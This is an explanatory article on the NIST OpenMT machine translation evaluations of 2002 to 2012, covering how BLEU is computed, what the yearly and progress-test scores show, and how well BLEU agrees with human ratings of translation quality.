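# The NIST OpenMT evaluations, 2002–2012, as a record of progress in statistical machine translation

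## How NIST tested translation systems and how BLEU scores them

Between 2002 and 2012, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, held eight evaluations of machine translation, a series known as OpenMT. Universities, companies and government laboratories ran their own systems on the same Arabic and Chinese texts and sent the English output to NIST, which scored it mainly with an automatic metric called BLEU. Because the series covered these two language pairs for a decade (later rounds added others), its scores appear to record progress, though how well they do so depends on what NIST tested and what BLEU measures.

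### Statistical machine translation

Most research groups of the period built statistical systems, which learn from parallel text, meaning text that people have already translated, such as government proceedings and news. *A Survey of Statistical Machine Translation* (Lopez, 2007) describes such a system as making a series of decisions about which English words to use for each piece of the source sentence and what order to put them in. Each decision has many options, so the system needs numerical scores to choose among them.

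*Edinburgh System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation* (Koehn, Axelrod and colleagues, 2005) describes a typical entry, from the University of Edinburgh. Its translation model is a table of phrase pairs with probabilities. The group calculated the probability of a foreign phrase given an English one by counting how often the two lined up in the parallel text and dividing by the number of times the English phrase lined up with anything. It did the same in the other direction. The language model, which involves only English, gives the probability of each word given the two words before it, and so favours output that reads like English. Smaller components deal with output length and with how far phrases move from their original positions.

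Each candidate translation *e* of a foreign sentence *f* then gets a total, λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + …, where each h is one component's score and each λ is that component's weight. The system searches for the candidate with the highest total. A tuning program sets the weights by trying different values on a small sample of sentences with known translations and keeping those that give the best automatic score, usually BLEU. Edinburgh's tuning sample was part of NIST's 2002 test set. Builders were thus optimizing their systems for BLEU long before NIST used it to score their output.

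### From TIDES to OpenMT

The series began under TIDES, a US military research programme on finding and extracting information across languages, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The first round was a rehearsal on Chinese text in December 2001. At a meeting the following month, Lavie, Vogel and colleagues (2002) noted in *DARPA TIDES MT Group Meeting* that human translators had beaten the machines on the automatic score, and laid out plans for a full test in June. The rehearsal probably explains why NIST gives two starting dates. In its plan for the June 2002 evaluation, NIST (2002) called it the first in a series, but the series' home page, NIST's *Open Machine Translation Evaluation* (2010), gives 2001. In the notes to the released 2002 test data, NIST (2010) says that it drove and coordinated the evaluations itself from the 2006 round onwards, as OpenMT.

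NIST ran its machine translation evaluations every year only in the first half of the series, though it has described them as "annual". An archived index, NIST's *Open Machine Translation Evaluation (OpenMT)*, lists a round for each year from 2001 to 2006, then rounds in 2008, 2009 and 2012. NIST (2007) announced that the round after summer 2006 would take place in January and February 2008. NIST's *OpenMT12 Evaluation* (2011) scheduled the round after June 2009 for April 2012, and that was the last regular one. A chart that spaces the rounds evenly will misrepresent the pace of the later years.

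### The 2005 evaluation, step by step

For 2005 NIST took 100 news articles in each language from two news agencies, Agence France-Presse and Xinhua, dated from 1 December 2004 to 24 January 2005. Groups could not train their systems on anything written or posted after 1 December, which kept the test articles out of the training data. NIST also obtained four independent human translations of every article, called reference translations, to compare with the machine output. Each translation agency had to use native speakers of both languages. The test set for each language came to roughly 25,000 words of English.

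In its evaluation plan, NIST (2005) asked groups to register by 30 April. On the morning of 9 May it e-mailed them the source texts, divided into numbered segments, typically of one sentence. Each group translated the whole set at its own site and had until noon on 13 May to return the English, segment for segment and in the same order. A group could submit several outputs, but the first counted as its primary entry. A program scored the files and usually returned a result within minutes. NIST then released the reference translations so that groups could study their errors, and held a compulsory workshop in June.

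The plan also called for native speakers of American English to rate the output's adequacy (how much of the reference's meaning it conveyed) and fluency (how well it read as English). These ratings took far longer than automatic scoring, and NIST expected to distribute them only after the workshop. It also left open the option of dropping them from later rounds if automatic scoring proved good enough.

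In August 2005, NIST published official results for twenty sites, ranging from Google and IBM to Fitchburg State College (NIST, 2005). In 2002, it had shared the scores only with participants and government sponsors, to keep the exercise scientific and to encourage newcomers and new approaches.

### Data tracks, and what the tests were not

Systems trained on more parallel text usually translate better, so NIST grouped entries by the training data they used. In the 2005 "unlimited data" track, groups could use any publicly available data from before the cut-off date. In the "large data" track, their parallel texts and bilingual dictionaries had to come from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes language data to researchers. Later rounds had "unconstrained" and "constrained" tracks based on the same principle. The 2002 evaluation also had a third track, for Chinese only,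 limited to 100,000 words of parallel text and a 10,000-word dictionary. NIST had dropped this track by 2005.

Koehn and colleagues' Edinburgh entry gained two BLEU points (a point is 0.01 on BLEU's scale from 0 to 1) on its tuning data when they trained it on both halves of a United Nations corpus instead of just the first. A larger language model added two more. But the wider track made little difference to Google, the strongest entrant, which entered both tracks in both languages. In each language, its two scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

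NIST's plan for the large data track restricted bilingual material but left English-only text as free as in the unlimited track, although the published results describe the track simply as LDC data. Neither track limited computing hardware. Edinburgh's biggest language model used 800 million words because its machines, with 5 gigabytes of memory, could handle no more. A group with better machines could train a bigger model within the rules. The tracks therefore kept the parallel text roughly constant but let the English-only text and hardware vary.

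NIST warned with the results that the evaluation "should not be considered a product testing exercise." It scored only output, which participants produced themselves, and companies mostly entered research systems that nobody could buy. The systems were tested on newswire, and their performance could change greatly with a different kind of text or amount of training data. A different task might have revealed other strengths and weaknesses in the same systems.

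### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM devised BLEU in 2001. Its central idea is that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*). BLEU measures closeness by counting the n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words, that the output shares with the human reference translations.

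BLEU first computes a precision, pₙ, for each *n* from 1 to 4. This is the number of n-grams in the output that match a reference, divided by the total number of n-grams in the output. If every match counted, an output that repeated "the" nine times would have perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the". BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often. Against a single reference with one "the", the nine repetitions score 1/9.

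Precision alone would also favour very short output, since a system could offer only the few words it was sure of. The brevity penalty, BP, deals with this. With *c* for the length of the output in words and *r* for the length of the reference, the full score is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

The fourth root makes this a geometric mean of the four precisions, so halving any one of them has the same proportional effect on the score. Output longer than the reference needs no separate penalty, because surplus words already lower the precisions. When there are several references, *r* is the length of the one closest in length to the output. NIST's own program used the shortest reference until version 13, according to the version history in *mteval v13a*.

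Suppose the reference is "the peace talks will resume in Cairo on Monday", which has nine words. Four possible outputs score as follows.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the peace talks will resume on Monday in Cairo | 9/9 | 6/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.57 |
| the peace talks will resume in Cairo on Sunday | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| the peace talks will resume in Paris on Monday | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
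| the peace talks will resume | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The second output scores far higher than the first, even though the first is a correct translation and the second gets the day wrong. Every word in the first is right, but the new order creates two word pairs that the reference lacks, "resume on" and "Monday in". Each pair is part of several longer sequences, so the output loses matches at every length above one. In the second output, "Sunday" is the last word of the sentence, so it spoils only one n-gram of each length. An equally bad mistake in the middle, "Paris" for "Cairo", spoils more of them and lowers the score to 0.66. BLEU has no term for meaning, so the score depends on how many sequences a difference interrupts.

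If a second reference translation reads "the peace talks will resume on Monday in Cairo", every n-gram of the first output has a match, and its score rises from 0.57 to 1. The "Sunday" output stays at 0.86, so the two outputs are now ranked correctly. This is why NIST paid for four translations of each article. It is also why scores against four references are not directly comparable to scores against one, even for identical output.

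The fourth output shows the brevity penalty. All its precisions are perfect, but it has five words and the reference has nine, so the penalty, e^(1 − 9/5), lowers its score to about 0.45. The penalty also lowered the score of Koehn and colleagues' 2005 Arabic system when they ran it on the 2004 test set. Its output was too short because they had tuned the weights on only 300 sentences from another year. It scored 34.3 points after a length penalty of 9.5 per cent. Adjusting the output length to that test set raised the score to 37.7.

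NIST's official figures are scores for whole test sets, not averages of sentence scores. The scoring program adds up the matches and the n-grams over all segments, then computes the four precisions and the penalty. If the first two outputs in the table were a test set of two sentences, the pooled precisions would be 17/18, 13/16, 9/14 and 7/12, and the score would be 0.73; the average of the two separate scores is 0.72. The difference matters more for poor output. A sentence with no matching four-word sequence has p₄ = 0 and so scores zero on its own, however good its individual words, whereas in a pooled count it adds no four-word matches but does not make the whole score zero. Pooling also reduces the effect of unlucky word order like that in the example. Over a hundred articles, it should affect most systems to a similar degree, though the formula does not guarantee this.

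### Why NIST adopted an automatic score

Before BLEU, panels of human raters evaluated translation systems. Papineni and colleagues considered this too expensive for rapid system development. They also called comparing successive evaluations often "a fool's errand", because the raters and texts changed and the criteria were vague. They wanted a cheap, repeatable measure that agreed with human judges. BLEU's reference translations only have to be paid for once, anyone can reuse them, and a test takes seconds, so a group can quickly check whether a change to its system has moved the score.

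IBM presented the idea behind BLEU at a TIDES meeting in Philadelphia in July 2001, and DARPA commissioned NIST to build a scoring program based on it. NIST had to check whether the scores agreed with human judgments. Doddington's *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* compared BLEU scores with human ratings of systems that translated French, Japanese, Spanish and Chinese into English. The correlations with adequacy and fluency were all above 90 per cent except for the fluency of Japanese-to-English systems, although each comparison covered only four to six systems. These results made BLEU a plausible substitute for the panels of human judges.

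NIST initially chose a variant of BLEU, proposed by Doddington, as its measure for supporting research. The variant gives more credit for rare n-grams, which carry more information than common ones, and penalizes output less for being slightly too short. By 2005, however, the official results used BLEU with n-grams of up to four words, and NIST (2006) named the same score as the official metric for the next round. In 2007, Lopez called automatic metrics controversial but credited them with speeding up development and encouraging competition between groups.

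When Doddington scored the same Chinese-to-English systems against different pairs of reference translations, the scores rose or fell for all systems together, and the ranking hardly changed. The choice of translators should therefore have little effect on the ranking within one year's test, but it does affect the level of the scores. Because each year's main test used new articles and new translations, a rise in scores from one year to the next could come from the test as well as from the systems. From 2008, NIST addressed this with a progress test, a set of texts that it kept secret and used again.

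## What the scores showed from 2002 to 2012

NIST published official scores for the 2005, 2006, 2008, 2009 and 2012 rounds. The table gives the best constrained-track score on each year's current test, the new test set made for that round.

| Year | Arabic | Chinese | Text in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | no official figure | no official figure | |
| 2005 | 0.5131 (Google) | 0.3531 (Google) | newswire |
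| 2006 | 0.4281 (Google) | 0.3393 (USC-ISI) | newswire, newsgroups, broadcast news |
| 2008 | 0.4557 (Google) | 0.3089 (Microsoft, NRC and SRI) | newswire, web |
| 2009 | 0.4834 (Cambridge) | no new test | newswire, web |
| 2012 | no new test | 0.3102 (BBN) | newswire, web |

The figures come from NIST's 2005 results, NIST (2006), NIST (2008), NIST (2009) and NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012). USC-ISI is the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California, NRC is Canada's National Research Council, and SRI and BBN are American research companies.

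The tests, the scoring program and the entrants changed from round to round, so the scores in the table don't form a reliable trend. Arabic scores were lower in 2009 than in 2005, and Chinese scores fell by more than four points between 2005 and 2012, but translation probably did not get worse in either language.

### The missing years

There is no reliable public series of scores for 2002 to 2004. NIST has released the test texts, reference translations and scoring programs for those years, so anyone can still score a system on the old tests, but doing so does not recover the original entries' scores.

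The best substitute comes from *Interpreting BLEU/NIST Scores*, in which Zhang, Vogel and Waibel scored seven unnamed systems on the 878 Chinese sentences of the June 2002 test. The highest BLEU score was 0.241. To see how much the scores depended on the choice of sentences, they drew about 2,000 new test sets from the original sentences, allowing repeats, and rescored the systems on each. The middle 95 per cent of the top system's scores ran from 0.232 to 0.250. They do not say which data track the systems belonged to.

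Other figures from these years are weaker evidence. *The Johns Hopkins University 2003 Chinese-English Machine Translation System* (Byrne, Khudanpur and colleagues, 2003) describes an entry to the 2003 round but reports BLEU only on older material, with scores of 0.2137 on the 206 sentences of the 2001 rehearsal and 0.1758 on 332 sentences from the 2002 test. The team also adjusted some of the system's settings separately for each of these sets, which tends to inflate scores. Edinburgh's 37.7 points on the 2004 Arabic test came from its 2005 system, so it is not a 2004 result.

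Improvement may have been fastest in these years. The best Chinese score rose by 11 points from 2002 to 2005, far more than in any later period, though this comparison assumes the two tests were equally hard. For Arabic, the blog post *Progress in Machine Translation* reproduces a slide by Charles Wayne of DARPA with sample output from 2002 and 2003. The 2002 sample is barely intelligible: "insistent Wednesday may recurred her trips to Libya tomorrow for flying." The post attributes the improvement over that year to a switch from translating single words to translating phrases, but calls the samples anecdotal evidence.

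### Harder texts and fewer references

Google's Arabic score fell by 8.5 points between 2005 and 2006. Three other groups entered the Arabic large data track under the same name in both years, and their scores also fell, USC-ISI's by 7.5 points, IBM's by 6.9 and Edinburgh's by 6.7. A harder test is a much more likely explanation than all four groups making their systems that much worse in a year.

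In 2006 NIST added posts from newsgroups (online discussion groups) and transcripts of broadcast news to the newswire. Google scored 0.4814 on the newswire, 0.3781 on the broadcast news and 0.3225 on the newsgroups, and 0.4281 overall. The added genres therefore account for about 5.3 points of the 8.5-point drop. The other 3.2 points were lost on the newswire, which had new articles, new reference translations and a third Arabic source, Assabah.

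The Chinese results were more mixed. Google lost 2.2 points but USC-ISI gained 3.2, so the best score fell only slightly, and tracking only that score would miss changes like these.

The wording of the source text also affects scores, even when the content is the same. For one part of the 2012 test, NIST (2012) had people translate English reference translations into Arabic in two styles, one close to the English and the other as if originally written in Arabic. All twelve Arabic systems scored higher on the version closer to English, by 1.4 to 2.3 points, which is as much as a good group gained in a year on the progress test.

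The number of reference translations has a larger effect. About half of the 2006 test came from GALE, another DARPA language programme, and had only one reference translation per text instead of four. The Google system that had scored 0.4281 scored 0.1826 on that half. The references do not explain the whole gap, because the GALE texts were different and included broadcast conversations. But on newswire alone, the same system scored 0.4814 with four references and 0.2647 with one. The GALE score was almost two-thirds lower than Google's 2005 score, so charting the two together would make its system appear to have become much worse in a year.

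### A different scoring program

In 2008 NIST scored every entry with two versions of BLEU, its own and IBM's original. The same output from IBM's Arabic system scored 0.4507 with NIST's version and 0.4276 with IBM's.

The main cause was the brevity penalty. NIST's program still based it on the shortest reference, while IBM's used the reference closest in length to the output. If the references for a text have 20, 26, 27 and 28 words and the output has 24, NIST's 2008 program would not penalize the output, because it is longer than the shortest reference. IBM's program would multiply the score by e^(1 − 26/24), or about 0.92, because the closest reference has 26 words.

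Groups that had tuned their systems to produce short output could therefore do well under one rule and worse under the other. If the first rule imposed no penalty, the drop in IBM's score matches output about 5 per cent shorter than the closest references. Google's Arabic score fell by only 0.3 points. For Chinese, the choice of scoring program changed the winner from the joint Microsoft, NRC and SRI entry to BBN.

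NIST switched to the closest reference length in 2009, and the two programs' scores then differed by no more than 0.1 points on any Arabic entry. This is good evidence that the choice of reference length had caused most of the earlier difference.

This change distorts the table above, where the best Chinese score appears almost unchanged between 2008 (0.3089) and 2012 (0.3102). With IBM's program, which used the closest reference in both years, the best score rose 1.3 points, from 0.2959 to 0.3091, although the two years used different sets of texts.

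### Who entered

The best score also depends on who takes part. Google led in both languages by more than 4.5 points in 2005 but did not enter in 2009 or 2012. Its absence could lower the top score even if the best systems were just as capable as before.

NIST listed GALE participants separately in the 2009 Arabic results because they had previously had access to the test data. Cambridge's 0.4834 comes from the GALE list. The best score among the other groups was 0.4773, from a joint entry by the University of Le Mans and the company SYSTRAN.

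Small differences between the top systems may also be due to chance. In 2008, NIST's significance test could not separate the four best Chinese systems, whose scores ran from 0.2999 to 0.3089. On the 2002 test, Zhang and colleagues' resampling could separate two systems that were 1.5 points apart, but not two that were 0.4 points apart.

### The progress test

In 2008 NIST offered participants the progress test alongside the current one. Groups that took it had to translate it blind, send NIST the output and then delete the source texts, their translations and anything derived from them. Keeping the test secret therefore depended partly on the groups following these rules. NIST told each group its score but published none of the scores that year.

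The texts were newswire and web pages that the Linguistic Data Consortium had collected in 2007, with four reference translations each. According to NIST (2013), the Arabic set had 135 documents in 1,378 segments and the Chinese set had 122 documents in 1,370 segments. NIST reused both unchanged in 2009 and 2012. The 2012 rules barred groups from training on anything dated July 2007, the month the test texts came from, to keep the test articles and close copies of them out of the training data. NIST released the sets after that round, so they could no longer serve as a secret test.

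The change to the brevity penalty could still have made the scores incomparable, so NIST rescored the 2008 output with the 2009 program, *mteval v13a*, and used the same program in 2012. Because the texts, references and scoring were fixed, any change in a group's score had to come from its system, including the hardware it ran on.

In 2008 and 2009, five groups took both the current and the progress tests in Arabic under the same training conditions. Their results show that the current tests could be misleading.

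| Group | Current tests, 2008 to 2009 | Progress test, 2008 to 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BBN | 0.4340 to 0.4680 (+3.4 points) | 0.4186 to 0.4379 (+1.9) |
| USC-ISI with Language Weaver | 0.4248 to 0.4763 (+5.2) | 0.4030 to 0.4296 (+2.7) |
| SRI | 0.4229 to 0.4527 (+3.0) | 0.4011 to 0.4087 (+0.8) |
| UPC-LSI (Barcelona) | 0.3021 to 0.3588 (+5.7) | 0.2956 to 0.3303 (+3.5) |
| AppTek (unconstrained) | 0.4483 to 0.4790 (+3.1) | 0.4195 to 0.3955 (−2.4) |

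Every group improved more on the current tests than on the progress test, where AppTek got worse. The most likely reason is that the 2009 current test was easier than the 2008 one, by around two points for most of these systems. GALE participants had earlier access to the data, but this cannot fully explain the gap, because UPC-LSI was outside GALE and had a similar one. The change of scoring program does not explain it either, because the new rule could only lower scores and would have made the 2009 gains look smaller.

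### Gains from 2008 to 2012

In its 2012 results, NIST published a history of progress-test scores for groups that had entered that year and at least once before. Five entries, all from the constrained track, have scores for all three rounds. The last two columns give the average gain in BLEU points per calendar year.

| Language and group | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 | Points per year, 2008–09 | Points per year, 2009–12 |
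|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, BBN | 0.4186* | 0.4379 | 0.4951 | +1.93 | +1.91 |
| Arabic, USC-ISI | 0.4030* | 0.4296 | 0.4551 | +2.66 | +0.85 |
| Chinese, BBN | 0.3055* | 0.3153 | 0.3292 | +0.98 | +0.46 |
| Chinese, NRC | 0.2480 | 0.2811 | 0.3372 | +3.31 | +1.87 |
| Chinese, USC-ISI | 0.2990* | 0.3225 | 0.3185 | +2.35 | −0.13 |

\* The 2008 entry combined the output of several systems.

BBN had the highest listed Arabic score in every round and gained about 1.9 points a year throughout. The best listed Chinese score rose by 1.7 points in the first year, from BBN's 0.3055 to USC-ISI's 0.3225, but by only 1.5 points over the next three, to NRC's 0.3372. Over the four years, the best listed score rose by 7.7 points for Arabic and 3.2 for Chinese.

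This is much better evidence of improvement than the yearly best scores. Between 2008 and 2009, the scores of all nine constrained entries for which NIST published progress results rose by 0.4 to 3.5 points. By 2012 only the score of USC-ISI's Chinese system had fallen, and the 0.4-point drop is small enough to be noise.

The overall figures can still hide opposite changes on different kinds of text. BBN's Chinese system gained 3.9 points on newswire between 2009 and 2012 but lost 2.5 on web text, so its overall gain in the table is modest.

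Some large gains are also weak evidence of progress in the state of the art. The University of Amsterdam's Arabic score rose 18 points, from 0.2824 in 2009 to 0.4638 in 2012, but BBN had nearly reached that level in 2009. Part of the gain may have come from fixing a fault, since the group had also submitted a late or corrected version of its 2009 entry for that year's current test. NRC's Chinese gains were also partly catching up, since it started almost six points behind BBN and finished slightly ahead.

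### How much the rates can bear

NIST designed the history to follow each group over time, and warned that comparisons between groups might be less meaningful. Choosing a "best listed score" compares groups, and it leaves out those that did not return. The omission matters little for 2012, when NIST published every group's progress score and the listed leaders were the actual leaders, but it may matter a good deal for Arabic in 2008. Google led BBN by 2.4 points on that year's current test when both were scored against the closest reference length. If Google had held the same lead on the progress test, it would have scored about 0.44, and the best Arabic score would have risen by 5.3 points by 2012 instead of 7.7.

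The asterisks in the table mark results affected by system combination, which merges the output of several systems into one translation and usually raises the score. BBN and USC-ISI entered combinations in 2008 but single systems in 2009, when NIST began listing the two kinds separately, so the table probably understates their first-year gains. Three groups entered both kinds in the constrained Arabic track in 2009, and combining added 0.4 to 1.0 points. On the Chinese progress test in 2012, it added 1.5 points for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and its partner, Wright State University.

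The rounds of early 2008, June 2009 and April 2012 were about 16 and 34 months apart, rather than one and three years. Over those intervals, BBN's Arabic scores rose by 1.4 points a year and then 2.0, which looks like acceleration. But if system combination added 0.4 to 1.0 points to BBN's 2008 score, the first rate becomes 1.7 to 2.2 points a year without it. A steady pace of about two points a year fits BBN's Arabic scores, but not those of USC-ISI, whose gains slowed after 2009.

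The Chinese slowdown remains after both corrections. Using the actual dates alone, scores rose by 1.3 points a year before June 2009 and 0.5 after it, and allowing for combination widens the difference. All three Chinese entries in the table also gained more slowly in the second interval. But each group has only two intervals, and the first covers a single step from one system to the next, which is too little data to distinguish a lasting slowdown from an unusually good round in 2009.

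## Whether a higher BLEU score meant a better translation

BLEU scores rose on the progress test while the texts stayed the same, but this shows that translation improved only if BLEU is a reliable measure of quality. The evidence that BLEU ranks systems correctly is fairly good for similar systems and poor for different kinds of system. The improvement in quality that a one-point gain represents also varies a good deal across the scale.

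### Ranking similar systems

The early case for BLEU rested on its very high correlation with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means that scores and ratings rise together in a straight line. Papineni and colleagues had 20 people rate English translations of 50 Chinese sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers who knew no Chinese, and 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers who also knew English. For Arabic it was 0.98, based on about 4,000 sentence ratings from 16 people.

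Each of these figures compares only five sets of translations, two of them by human translators. Human translations were far better than machine output at the time, and BLEU gave them clearly higher scores. That gap alone produces a high correlation, however badly BLEU ranks the machines. Suppose three machines score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 and get ratings of 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2, while two translators score 0.30 and 0.32 and get ratings of 4.5 and 4.6. BLEU ranks the machines in the reverse order of their ratings, but the correlation is still 0.98.

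Doddington avoided this problem by analysing six commercial Chinese-to-English systems separately from seven professional translators, and still found a correlation above 0.9 for the systems. BLEU ranked one pair of systems in the wrong order for adequacy, and their scores were close. The translators scored well above the machines, but BLEU's ranking of them agreed much less with the human ratings, even though the raters saw real differences in quality between them. Doddington suggested that professionals differ in ways too subtle for n-gram counts to capture. This limitation mattered little while machine output was poor, but it suggests that BLEU becomes less informative as translation improves.

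*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared BLEU scores with NIST judges' ratings for six fully automatic research systems in the 2005 Arabic evaluation. All six were phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same parallel text. BLEU accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their adequacy ratings and 74 per cent in their fluency ratings. This is good support for using BLEU to compare systems of the same type. But the six BLEU scores ranged from about 0.40 to 0.51, so the result does not show that BLEU can rank systems whose scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

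### Ranking different kinds of system

NIST's judges also rated a seventh Arabic entry, from Linear B in the UK. Its statistical system offered alternative English phrases, and people who knew no Arabic chose among them, corrected the English and used search engines to check the spelling of names. These people and search engines had information from after the training cut-off, so NIST placed the entry in neither data track and called it "not directly comparable" to the others. Its BLEU score was 0.4300, lower than those of five automatic systems, but the judges ranked it first.

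Adding Linear B's entry reduced the share of variation in adequacy scores that BLEU accounted for from 87 to 14 per cent, and in fluency scores from 74 to 0.2 per cent. One sentence, about Iran boycotting a conference, shows how this could happen. The system with the second-highest BLEU score garbled it and left out the boycott, while Linear B's translation was clear and complete. The garbled version matched 27 words and ten four-word sequences in the references, and Linear B's matched a similar number, 24 words and twelve four-word sequences. But two judges gave the garbled version 3 and 2 out of 5 for both adequacy and fluency, and Linear B's version 5 and 4. Linear B wrote "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where it had "meddling". BLEU counts a synonym as a match only if one of the references contains it.

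Callison-Burch and colleagues also argued from BLEU's formula that a better score need not mean a better translation. Wherever two neighbouring words in the output do not form a matching pair, the sentence can be cut and the pieces rearranged without losing a match. One 2005 output had 18 words and punctuation marks and ten matching pairs, which leaves eight pieces and 8! = 40,320 possible orders. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm to the American plane", and it gets the same score as the original. Some sentences from the system with the second-highest score had more than 10⁷³ possible orders. Words that match nothing can also be replaced, so "black" and "helicopters" could stand in for "when" and "taken" without changing the score.

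This proves that translations with equal scores can differ greatly in quality, but not that they often did. Real systems do not shuffle their output at random, because their language models give higher probability to word sequences that look like English. The number of possible orders that give the same score also falls as the output gets closer to the references.

Linear B is a limited counterexample too. People helped produce its output, so it does not show BLEU misranking two machines. Callison-Burch had also written Linear B's system description for the evaluation. But the paper's second experiment compared three fully automatic systems translating French into English. One was Systran, which used hand-written rules. The other two were statistical systems, one trained on about 15 million words per language and the other on a 64th of that data. The group chose the smaller system because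 its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality. This may be partly because the statistical systems were trained on the same kind of parliamentary proceedings as the test, which would have helped them match the references' wording.

The highest BLEU score and the highest human score had already gone to different systems on NIST's own June 2002 Chinese test. Of the seven systems that Zhang and colleagues scored, the one with the highest BLEU score, 0.241, had a combined human score for adequacy and fluency of 4.97 out of 10. A rule-based system had the best human score, 5.62, but a BLEU score of 0.182. Both differences were statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues thought that the rule-based output was more fluent and that its BLEU score did not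 reflect this.

The reported correlation between BLEU and the human scores was just 0.38 across all seven systems. A second system had probably lost BLEU points because of formatting errors that the human raters ignored. Without that system and the rule-based one, the published averages of the other five correlate at about 0.7, still well below the early results.

BLEU is therefore a poor guide to how rule-based entries compared with statistical ones. On the 2005 Arabic test, for example, SYSTRAN scored 0.1079 and Google scored 0.5131, a gap that may exaggerate how much worse SYSTRAN's translations were. The bias against rule-based systems matters less for the leading scores in the later rounds, as long as the leaders were statistical systems with similar designs.

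### Systems tuned on BLEU

Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for comparing phrase-based statistical systems with each other and for tracking "broad, incremental changes to a single system". The progress tests come close to this second use because they track each group's scores on the same texts, although a group can change its system a great deal in four years.

However, groups also tuned their systems on BLEU. Most of the six automatic entries from 2005 had done this with minimum error rate training, which Franz Och published in 2003. Callison-Burch and colleagues accepted this practice until a better metric came along. But it can raise BLEU more than it raises quality, for instance by fitting output length to the brevity penalty. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) warns that even a slight resemblance between a metric and the training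 objective can artificially inflate results.

Optimizing translation systems for a metric can substantially weaken the metric's agreement with human ratings, as a recent test shows. WMT, an annual series of shared tasks for machine translation, has people rate the competing systems and then checks which metrics agree with them. Some of the 2025 systems had been optimized for neural metrics such as COMET, which learns from human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports a second analysis limited to systems that were unlikely to have been optimized in this way. COMET's agreement with the human ratings rose from 0.71 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect. BLEU's stayed at 0.77, probably because few developers now optimize for it, whereas in 2005 it was the metric they optimized for.

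If every group tunes on BLEU, all their scores should be inflated by a similar amount, which distorts rankings only slightly. Gains over time can be distorted more if they span the years when groups adopted the method. Och published it between the 2002 and 2005 evaluations, so it may account for some of the 11-point rise in the best Chinese score over that period. The progress-test gains are less likely to be inflated, because tuning on BLEU was already common among the leading groups before 2008.

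### What a BLEU point is worth

Zhang and colleagues' resampling showed that a gap of 0.4 BLEU points on the 2002 test was too small to be reliable. Even a reliable difference can be too small for readers to notice. Lavie and colleagues compared pairs of systems in 14 language pairs and estimated that a gap of 0.87 points gave 80 per cent confidence that the BLEU difference was statistically significant. The gap had to be 3.0 points to give the same confidence that human ratings would show a significant difference in the same direction.

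By this standard, the 7.7-point rise in the best listed Arabic score between 2008 and 2012 very likely reflects a real improvement in quality. The 3.2-point rise for Chinese barely passes, and most of the gains between 2008 and 2009 do not. The threshold is a rough guide for the NIST tests, since the 2025 systems were much better and BLEU compared them with one reference translation instead of four. Lavie and colleagues also warn against using the threshold in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

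The meaning of a one-point gain in BLEU probably also changes along the scale. Papineni and colleagues found that single-word matches best predicted adequacy, while longer sequences better predicted fluency. They suggested counting longer sequences as systems improved, but NIST's official score kept a maximum of four words. A gain at the low end may therefore mean that a system is producing more of the right words, while the same gain higher up may mean smoother English.

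A particular BLEU score also does not correspond to a fixed level of quality. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports on translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen by ChatGPT and Claude. Three translations that received near-perfect human scores, between 95.7 and 97.9, had BLEU scores of 0.09 to 0.18. The best system that Zhang and colleagues scored on the 2002 Chinese test had a higher BLEU score, 0.241. The Galen scores were lower partly because there were few reference translations and partly because the text can be translated in many valid ways.

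### Human evidence that translation improved

The best independent check on the period comes from European languages. For *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues recruited nearly a thousand online workers to rate the output of the best WMT systems from 2007 and 2012. They rated the fluency or adequacy of one translation at a time on a 100-point scale. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of anyone who did not reliably score these lower than the undamaged ones.

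The two years had different test texts, so Graham and colleagues also had one current system translate both sets. Its translations of the 2012 set scored 5.9 points lower for fluency and 8.3 points lower for adequacy. The group took these differences as the amount by which the test had become harder, and added them to the observed gains of 4.5 and 2.0 points. This gave average improvements of 10.4 points in fluency and 10.3 in adequacy. The BLEU gain, calculated in the same way, was 13.5 points.

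| Translation direction | Fluency gain | Adequacy gain | BLEU gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 22.1 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| English to Spanish | 12.4 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| German to English | 9.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Spanish to English | 9.2 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| English to French | 8.8 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| French to English | 10.3 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| English to German | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.5 |

Larger BLEU gains generally went with larger human-rated gains, and the correlation between the BLEU and adequacy columns is 0.97. But adequacy rose by a full point per BLEU point for German to English and by only 0.4 points for English to German, where fluency did not improve.

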